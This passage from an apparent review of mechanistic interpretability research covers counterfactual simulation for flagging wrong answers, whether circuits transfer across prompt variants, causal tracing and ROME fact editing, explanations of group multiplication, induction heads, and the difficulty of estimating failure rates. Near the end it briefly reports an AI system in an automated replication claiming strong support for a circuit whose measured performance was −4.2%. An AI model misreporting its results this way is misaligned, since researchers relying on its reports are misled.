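| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | A Japanese template; different example cities |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta; an extra option, "The correct answer is A" |
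| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage is from | Longer passages; a reworded question |

The researchers changed features that shouldn't matter to the task and picked changes that lowered accuracy, by between 1 and 27 percentage points. These count as altered prompts rather than targeted ones, because no mechanism had implied that the model would do worse on them. The aim was to tell right answers from wrong ones, and each test set contained equal numbers of both.

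Their main method, counterfactual simulation, turns the interchange intervention into a check on a single answer. For the name task, it works as follows.

1. Collect ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. Use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores an intermediate value, in this case whether the answer is the first or the second name.
2. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the activation at that place.
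3. Run the model on one of the ordinary prompts, overwriting the same place with the recorded activation.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer after this swap. If the value for the new prompt is "first", the model should now give the first name in the ordinary prompt.
5. Repeat this with several ordinary prompts. The more often the swap gives the expected answer, the more likely it is that the model's original answer was right.

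The reasoning is that if the model solved the new prompt in its usual way, the value it stored should still work in other prompts. If the value doesn't work there, the model probably reached its answer another way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the stored value and uses the classifier's confidence instead of swapping the value into other prompts.

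Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. Correctness probes are classifiers trained on labelled right and wrong answers to recognise errors from the model's activations, without regard to what those activations do. They scored every method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUC-ROC, the ranking measure from Bugaud's study.

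Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines across the ten kinds of altered prompt, and it scored highest on eight of them. Results for seven of the ten show that the gains were very uneven.

| Altered prompts | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 | +0.230 |
| PriceTag: another currency sign | 0.631 | 0.856 | +0.225 |
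| RAVEL: different example cities | 0.858 | 0.931 | +0.073 |
| MMLU: extra option | 0.770 | 0.810 | +0.040 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 | +0.033 |
| RAVEL: Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.939 | +0.031 |
| UnlearnHP: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.860 | −0.071 |

Across these seven cases, simulation beat the best baseline for each by an average of about 8 points, and beat the model's unadjusted confidence in the first words of its answer by about 15. The first comparison is somewhat unfair to simulation because nobody knows beforehand which baseline will do best on a new kind of prompt. The gain on the reworded Harry Potter question was smaller than the standard deviation of simulation's score (0.056), so it may be due to chance.

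The largest gains came on tasks with well-understood algorithms. For MMLU, the known mechanism covers only how the model picks an option from a list, not algebra or law. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why simulation did no better than confidence scores on ordinary MMLU questions. On ordinary prompts, simulation beat the baselines on the names and countries tasks but lost to at least one baseline on the other three.

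Simulation's advantage was clearest when the model made more errors. In one version of RAVEL, the prompt begins with two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model got 89% of the answers right, and simulation and the best confidence score both reached about 0.93. With Surinamese cities, the model got 72% right, and the best confidence score fell to 0.739 while simulation stayed at 0.931.

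Counterfactual simulation uses the model's activations on the new prompt, so it doesn't forecast from the prompt alone. It assesses an answer only after the model has given it. It could help flag doubtful answers, but it can't be used to identify in advance which prompts will cause trouble, as the bracket circuit was. It still tests the mechanism. If the stored value had nothing to do with how the model solves the task, transplanting it should reveal little about whether the answer was right.

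For the fourth step, Huang and colleagues write that the expected value can come from either the new prompt or the model's answer. However, anyone who works out from the prompt whether the first or second name is right already knows the right answer and can check the model directly. A score close to 1 would then be less surprising, and of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer. Taking the value from the model's answer avoids this problem, but if the model clearly stores the wrong value and answers accordingly, the swap will still work and the method will rate the wrong answer as right.

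The balanced test sets also make the method look more useful than it might be in practice. Only 4% of the answers on longer Harry Potter passages were wrong. If a method caught 80% of those errors and flagged 20% of the right answers, about one in seven flagged answers would be wrong.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether activations that pass more swap tests are better predictors of whether the model's answer is right. They generally were, but some activations in early layers passed nearly every test and still predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computes those values easily even when it later makes a mistake. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swap tests passed, therefore doesn't measure how well a mechanism will predict errors.

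### Moving a circuit to other prompts

Researchers can use altered prompts to test whether a circuit found on one version of a task still reproduces the network's behaviour on another version. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists what is in each of several boxes, then gives an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box A contains the", for the model to complete.

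They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some changed the wording, others added people or boxes, and others replaced names with labels such as "Person X". For each variant, a program searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores. Rai and colleagues then measured its faithfulness on 200 test prompts from the same variant and from others:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated network) / (full network − fully ablated network)

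Each term is an average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9, and the fully ablated network 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated network, and a negative value means it scores worse.

When Rai and colleagues moved a circuit from one variant to another, they compared it with the circuit they had found on the second variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the moved circuit scored lower by more than a noise margin. They set this margin by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much a single circuit's score varied.

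| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transferred in both directions, though 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) worked. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

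Some losses were large. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but the full table gives 0.80.) A researcher who had called the first circuit "the entity-binding circuit" would have made a badly wrong prediction about the eighth box.

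Rai and colleagues think the strongest evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions. In the table below, the numbers in parentheses are the scores of the circuit found on the variant being tested.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names; letters for names | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
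| Llama | Names; letters for names | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen | Names; letters for names | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | Three people; extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Llama | First box; eighth box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen | Third box; eighth box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth box; eighth box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

Several of these failures are small. A circuit that scores 0.92 where the local circuit scores 0.98 has arguably transferred quite well. The noise margin also shrinks as the number of test prompts grows, so with enough data almost any difference would count as a failure. This resembles Meehl's complaint about null hypotheses, except that here more data makes it easier to conclude that mechanisms differ. Serlin and Lapsley's good-enough principle would require choosing a fixed tolerance beforehand. With a tolerance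 of 10 percentage points, four of the seven pairs would still fail in both directions.

The comparison with the local circuit has a problem too, because the search doesn't always find a good one. A transfer may therefore count as a success only because the local circuit was poor. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on prompts that name the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, whereas the circuit found on the passive sentences themselves scored 0.52. The giver-first circuit also beat the local one on four of the six other variants.

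The connections also don't clearly show different mechanisms. For the seven pairs, the Jaccard index between the two circuits ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, far above the 0.026 expected from random circuits of that size, so the circuits share many connections. Even circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58, so some of the difference would appear without a change of task.

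If a circuit fails to transfer to new inputs, the claim that it carries out the whole task is false. Researchers often make this claim implicitly when they name a circuit after a task. The narrower claim, that the circuit works on the prompts used to find it, can still be true.

Using more varied prompts may hide the problem instead of solving it. In Llama, Rai and colleagues found that an addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while a box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. Its high scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. The result did not hold with a cruder search program, whose mixed circuit scored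 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts that seem to depend on the same connections before searching for circuits. Their program largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, and in four of those pairs the circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants. On the remaining pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the prompts at random. The groups are still hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism.

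### When the circuit succeeds and the algorithm fails

One of Rai and colleagues' variants happens to repeat the experiment with the extra mention of Mary. GPT-2 small got only 68.4% of these prompts right, compared with about 99% of ordinary ones. Qwen and Llama got 99.8% and 100%, so the prompts aren't difficult for every language model. These results support the original prediction about GPT-2.

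GPT-2 did even worse on sentences with three people, however, getting only 60.8% right. In these sentences, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, and then John and Mary give someone a drink. The three-step algorithm gets the right answer, because removing the repeated names leaves only Sam. A researcher who relied on the algorithm would have correctly predicted trouble with the extra mention of Mary but wrongly predicted none with three people. Since GPT-2's error rate can rise sharply even where the algorithm gives no reason to expect it, a correct prediction of more errors is less impressive.

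*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports running Wang and colleagues' circuit by itself on prompts that repeat both names. According to the algorithm, the circuit should have no name left to output, but it output the right name and performed significantly better than the full network. Most of its heads attended to much the same words as on ordinary prompts.

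The circuit can do this because its duplicate token and induction heads, which detect repetition, work mainly at the second "John". The name at that position is always the giver's, so it is always the wrong answer. The circuit suppresses it whether or not "Mary" also occurs twice. The paper calls this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject. One of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full network, but attends mainly to "John" in the circuit.

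The ablation probably explains this difference. Wang and colleagues specified which heads belong to their circuit at each word, so the circuit includes the duplicate token heads at the second "John" but not at other words. On ordinary prompts, this hardly matters because no other name is repeated. When "Mary" is repeated too, the ablation removes the signal that would have interfered with the network's prediction.

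The same heads work on more kinds of prompt than anyone had tested, but the original explanation is wrong about what they compute. Its algorithm removes every repeated name, whereas the circuit suppresses the name at one particular position. These two rules always give the same answer on ordinary prompts, so testing more ordinary prompts could not have distinguished them. They give different answers on prompts where both names occur twice, and there the circuit's answers fit the second rule. The circuit also describes the network poorly on those prompts, because it gives right answers where the network is often wrong.

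| Basis of the forecast | When both names occur twice |
|---|---|
| The stated algorithm | No name is left |
| The circuit run by itself | The right name |
| What the full network did | The wrong name on 23.4% of Wang and colleagues' prompts |

On these prompts, the algorithm was a better guide to GPT-2's behaviour than the circuit it was supposed to describe. Someone running the circuit would have predicted few errors, while someone applying the algorithm would have expected trouble, though without knowing how much.

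## Mechanistic predictions that were tested and failed

Circuits for this task seem not to reproduce most of GPT-2's errors on other prompts either. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared GPT-2's answers with those of several circuits, including one that researchers had found by hand. The circuits gave the same answer as the network 97.3% to 99.5% of the time when the network was right, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time when it was wrong. An overall average would hide this difference, because a circuit that never made a mistake would still match a network with a 1% error rate on 99% of prompts. Zhang found the same pattern in many circuits for other tasks and concludes that a circuit has to reproduce a network's errors before it can count as an explanation.

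After a failure like this, researchers can give up the claim about the mechanism, narrow it, or blame an auxiliary assumption. Three disputes have gone on long enough to show which of these they chose.

### Facts in the middle layers

The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in the network such facts come from. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise version of activation patching that Zhang and Nanda later compared with swaps. The experimenter adds noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", restores one activation to its normal value, and measures how much this raises the probability of "Seattle".

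Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the network's hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution around that point brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the network knows about a subject as it processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

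If an MLP stores the fact, changing that MLP's parameters should change the fact the network recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME, which treats one matrix in the MLP, W, as a memory of paired keys and values. To make the network place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes the activation that the landmark's name usually produces as the key, k. It then searches for a value, v, that would make the network answer "Paris", and changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

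After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in practically every case on a set of false facts compiled by Meng and colleagues, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, the right answer still had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down slightly from 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that they understood both where the network stores facts and how.

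### Tracing a fact and editing it

That comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific prediction about individual facts. Tracing results differ from fact to fact, and some facts seem to be stored in much earlier or later layers than the ones people usually edit. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, an edit should succeed more at layers where tracing finds a strong effect for that fact.

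They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Both probabilities are for the false answer the edit is meant to produce. For example, raising that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. It was close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores each kind of information explained.

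| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer had been edited, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer alone. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second data set, GPT-2 XL and a different way of locating facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and several other kinds of edit, using four editing methods. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain,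 but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing helped most with an artificial task that resembled tracing, in which the edit had to make the network answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. With ordinary fine-tuning (further training of selected parameters), tracing added about 3 points on this task. The improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but picking an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

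Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a network carries information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They don't conclude that tracing gives the wrong location. Every layer adds to the same running lists, so an edit in one layer may override information from others. The core claim about recall can therefore still be true, but we can no longer assume that the best place to edit a fact is where the network stores it.

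This defence also removes some of the original evidence. If tracing and editing test different things, edits can neither confirm nor refute a location. Meng and colleagues relied on edits for confirmation, so a defender of their account can't dismiss Hase and colleagues' result as irrelevant and still count the successful edits in its favour.

Meng and colleagues had suggested that a network could store any fact equally well in any of its middle MLP layers. If so, the choice of middle layer shouldn't matter much, and Hase and colleagues' result is less surprising. But Hase and colleagues also changed the answer by using ROME to edit layer 1 or layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, so successful edits at a middle layer were a weak test of the claim that middle layers are special.

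### The same location in a different kind of model

The core claim did better on models that nobody had used to develop it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Because these models can use the words on both sides of a blank, while GPT-style models use only the preceding words, they might well have recalled facts somewhere else. In the paper's two main models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name.

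The effect was much weaker than in comparable GPT-style models. For the third of facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best layers recovered 31% of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 86% in a Llama model of about the same size. The gap was similar when Park and Jo compared facts that the two models were equally confident about. The location was the same as in GPT-style models, but recall seemed to be more spread out.

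Park and Jo also compared how tracing and editing success ranked the layers. The rank correlation, which measures how far two orderings agree, was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Three ways of locating recall agreed closely in both models, so unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream. The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared average results for each layer, not results for individual facts. Park and Jo still chose which layers to edit by trying them all.

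A second prediction failed in a more useful way. Edits that worked for one-token answers should also have worked at the same location for longer ones, but in LLaDA only 59.5% of edits succeeded for two-token answers and 26.5% for four-token answers. Park and Jo had optimised each edit for a completely blank answer, but the model also has to continue from partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation improved editing substantially. Blaming an auxiliary assumption was reasonable here because the diagnosis led to a new prediction that succeeded.

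Other ways of locating facts may help more with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited facts about athletes at locations chosen by hand, at locations found by causal tracing, and without choosing a location. Only the hand-chosen locations minimized the loss of the model's other abilities. On a broader set of facts, however, the choice made little difference to the model's general knowledge. Hase and colleagues' result therefore counts against using causal tracing to choose a layer, but doesn't show that knowledge of mechanisms can never help.

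### Edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, checked how often an edit would succeed if the claimed location were wrong. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B and made the model's answers more truthful by adjusting them. This seemed to show that the heads represent truthfulness.

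Wang and Veitch first repeated the experiment with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This proper control group made the result look fairly convincing, but the researchers had calculated the adjustments from the same activations they used to choose the heads. A head that the probes read poorly may therefore also have received a poor adjustment.

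Wang and Veitch therefore optimized an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning attention throughout the model, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as the fine-tuning, and the probes had not rated any of the five highly.

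In this experiment, edits succeeded about as often at random locations as at the claimed one, so a successful edit was almost no evidence for the claimed location. The trained edits may have supplied some of the truthful behaviour themselves, much as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could carry out an algorithm for the network. That would explain why so many locations worked, but it wouldn't make the successful edits better evidence. The study covers only one concept in one model. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still differ from other heads.

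### Two explanations of group multiplication

The dispute over group multiplication suggests that researchers disagree no less about networks trained on pure mathematics than about facts in a language model, even though those facts are messier. Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for better auditing.

A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the set. One example, S₅, contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and output their combination. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, and the right answer for each is known.

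Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A toy model of universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each rearrangement can be assigned a small matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, a network converts its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights combined entries from one family of matrices, known as an irreducible representation.

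*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) reported a different pattern, in which a neuron's weights are nearly constant within certain subsets of the group, called cosets. One such subset contains the 24 rearrangements that send object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement belongs to that subset. Otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of the 96 answers outside it. With enough neurons like this, the right answer could get the highest score without the network multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues supported this account with a series of interventions on the network.

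Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions of the neurons were correct, since every network they examined had both patterns. But the descriptions left out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how the network multiplies the matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account fitted many possible choices of weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

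The interventions hadn't exposed this gap. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that they knew didn't fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. The original experiment could have counted against the account, but it gave only weak support because the results would have been similar if the account were false.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation adds a geometric structure. For S₅, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which each element of the group permutes. The network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, so a complete set has at least 25. This helps explain why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The rarer one needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies,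 so they didn't predict the difference in advance, but the size of the matrices alone gave no reason to expect it.

### What the proofs showed

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, the method Gross and colleagues used for networks that find the largest number. The proof works in four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far the right answer is ahead of every other answer in the idealised network.
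3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

They trained 100 networks on S₅, all of which were perfectly accurate.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
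| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% |

Proofs based on the new explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks.

The coset explanation's guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it, as with poor guarantees in Gross and colleagues' proofs. The result mainly reflects how much the explanation left unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

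Wu and colleagues' own explanation failed for almost half the networks. The averages in the table imply that the 45 networks that didn't fit the explanation on inspection had guarantees of practically zero. Some of these networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a set of numbers that should have been the same for all pairs varied. Wu and colleagues accepted that they understood only about half of the networks, and they say the failed proofs revealed this.

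These differences were found by investigating networks with poor guarantees, so the 91.7% for the remaining networks partly reflects that selection. A riskier test would be to train another 100 networks, use the same criteria to predict which will have good guarantees, and only then run the proofs.

Researchers had already found two algorithms for a simpler task, addition modulo a fixed number. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small network adds by rotation, like someone who moves the hour hand of a clock forward 9 hours and then 5 more to reach 2. Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm and found that other networks use a different one, which they called Pizza. A Pizza network places both numbers on a circle, averages their positions, and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is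 at the centre and has no direction, so the network needs other circles for these cases. Its confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers, unlike that of a Clock network. Fairly small changes to a network's design could determine which algorithm it learned. These findings refuted the idea that every network would solve this task in the same way, but not the account of the original network.

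### Induction heads and in-context learning

The third dispute is about in-context learning, a much broader ability. In-context learning means that a language model can improve at a task by using information from earlier in the same text, without any change to its parameters. Researchers who study it don't always measure the same thing.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It proposed that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, might be responsible for most of this improvement, even in large models. The improvement appeared abruptly during training, at about the time that induction heads formed. Altering the design of small models to make induction heads easier to form changed when the improvement appeared, and removing these heads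 from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper acknowledged that its evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured whether models could perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", for instance, a model should continue with "short". Copying earlier words couldn't supply this answer, because "short" hasn't appeared. They compared induction heads, which copy earlier words, with function vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share. They removed heads of each kind from 12 language models and found that performance depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models.

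This result refutes the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism for learning from examples in those models. It doesn't directly refute Olsson and colleagues' claim about later tokens, since a model can get better at predicting names and phrases that recur in a long text without getting better at finding opposites. But they had also argued that induction heads can go beyond copying to match and continue more abstract patterns, and the result counts against extending that argument to learning from examples in general.

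Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads may therefore help a model develop in-context learning even if function vector heads carry it out later. That would explain why induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, and why this timing is weak evidence about what induction heads do in the finished model.

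To test the original claim more directly, researchers could remove the induction heads from a large model and measure again how much the loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. If it normally falls by 0.4 and induction heads are responsible for most of that drop, removing them should shrink the drop by more than 0.2, provided that other heads don't compensate. This prediction is loose, since half of the range from no effect to losing the whole drop would satisfy it, but a reduction of less than 0.2 would count against the claim. Researchers would also have to define an induction head beforehand, or a defender could explain away a failed test by counting more heads as induction heads.

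### Why nobody can give a failure rate

Nobody seems to have published a census of mechanistic predictions or a meta-analysis of attempts to replicate them, so it is unclear how often predictions like these fail.

The following figures don't measure how often mechanistic predictions fail in general. Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses were rejected, but they all came from one project on tiny networks. Lin and Liu's audit of ten papers counted missing statements rather than failed predictions. Four of Shi and colleagues' six circuits failed at least one test, but the tests compared them with an ideal that few researchers would claim to have reached.

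Efforts to replicate published work have begun. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies in one place. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes with code that reproduces key findings from the methods it covers. Such code makes published results easier to check, but reproducing a result with the same method and prompts doesn't test whether the explanation predicts anything new.

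AI systems may greatly reduce the work of replication. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system for interpretability research that its developers tested on 16 recent papers covering nine topics. But they chose the papers to measure how reliably AI systems carry out experiments, not to estimate how often published findings fail to replicate. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and half had failed to replicate, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

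A failed replication by an AI system may also be the system's fault. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports an automated evaluation of interpretability research in which checks on the quality of execution failed 60% of the time, often because of missing software or mistakes in handling a model's internal parts. In one replication, an AI system concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%. In another, the evaluation reported a discrepancy because a correlation was 0.72 instead of the original 0.66. Counting all of these as failures would provide very little evidence about mechanisms.

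Lan and colleagues note that negative results and failed replications often appear only in forum posts, chat servers or private messages, where other researchers may never find them. If researchers tested 100 predictions, half of them failed, and 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures were published, readers would see 45 successes and 10 failures. The failure rate would appear to be about 18% instead of 50%.

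The choice of tasks probably makes published explanations look more reliable too. Researchers often study behaviours that seem simple enough to explain, as Gao and colleagues did with their three tasks and Lindsey and colleagues with their case studies. Predictions about those behaviours may succeed more often than predictions about the network's other behaviours.

Most claims never get an independent test. Researchers are more likely to retest a famous claim, or one they already doubt, so the failure rate could be higher among retested claims than across the whole field. Nobody knows whether this bias outweighs the effect of unpublished failures.

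A useful survey would start with a random sample of published claims. For each claim, researchers would agree on a prediction about new inputs or new networks and a standard for passing, then run the test and publish the result either way. For many claims this would take fairly little effort, because the models are public. If 20 of 50 claims failed, the estimated failure rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

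In the disputes above, the researchers mostly narrowed a claim or dropped an assumption that connected it to the test, and they kept the observations that had suggested the claim.

| Original claim | Prediction that failed | Result | What had to go | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer MLPs recall facts | Tracing a fact shows which layer to edit | Tracing added 0.1 points to the variance explained | The assumption that the best place to edit is where the network stores the fact | Evidence that MLPs recall facts at the end of the subject's name |
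| Networks multiply group elements using matrices or cosets | Either account explains the whole computation | Neither gave a useful guarantee of accuracy | The claim that either account was complete | Both descriptions of individual neurons |
| Networks do modular addition by rotation | Other networks trained on the task do the same | Some networks average positions instead | The claim that the algorithm is universal | The account of the original network |
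| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Removing them does the most damage to learning from examples | Function vector heads mattered more, especially in larger models | The extension to learning from examples | The claim about later tokens, still uncertain in large models |
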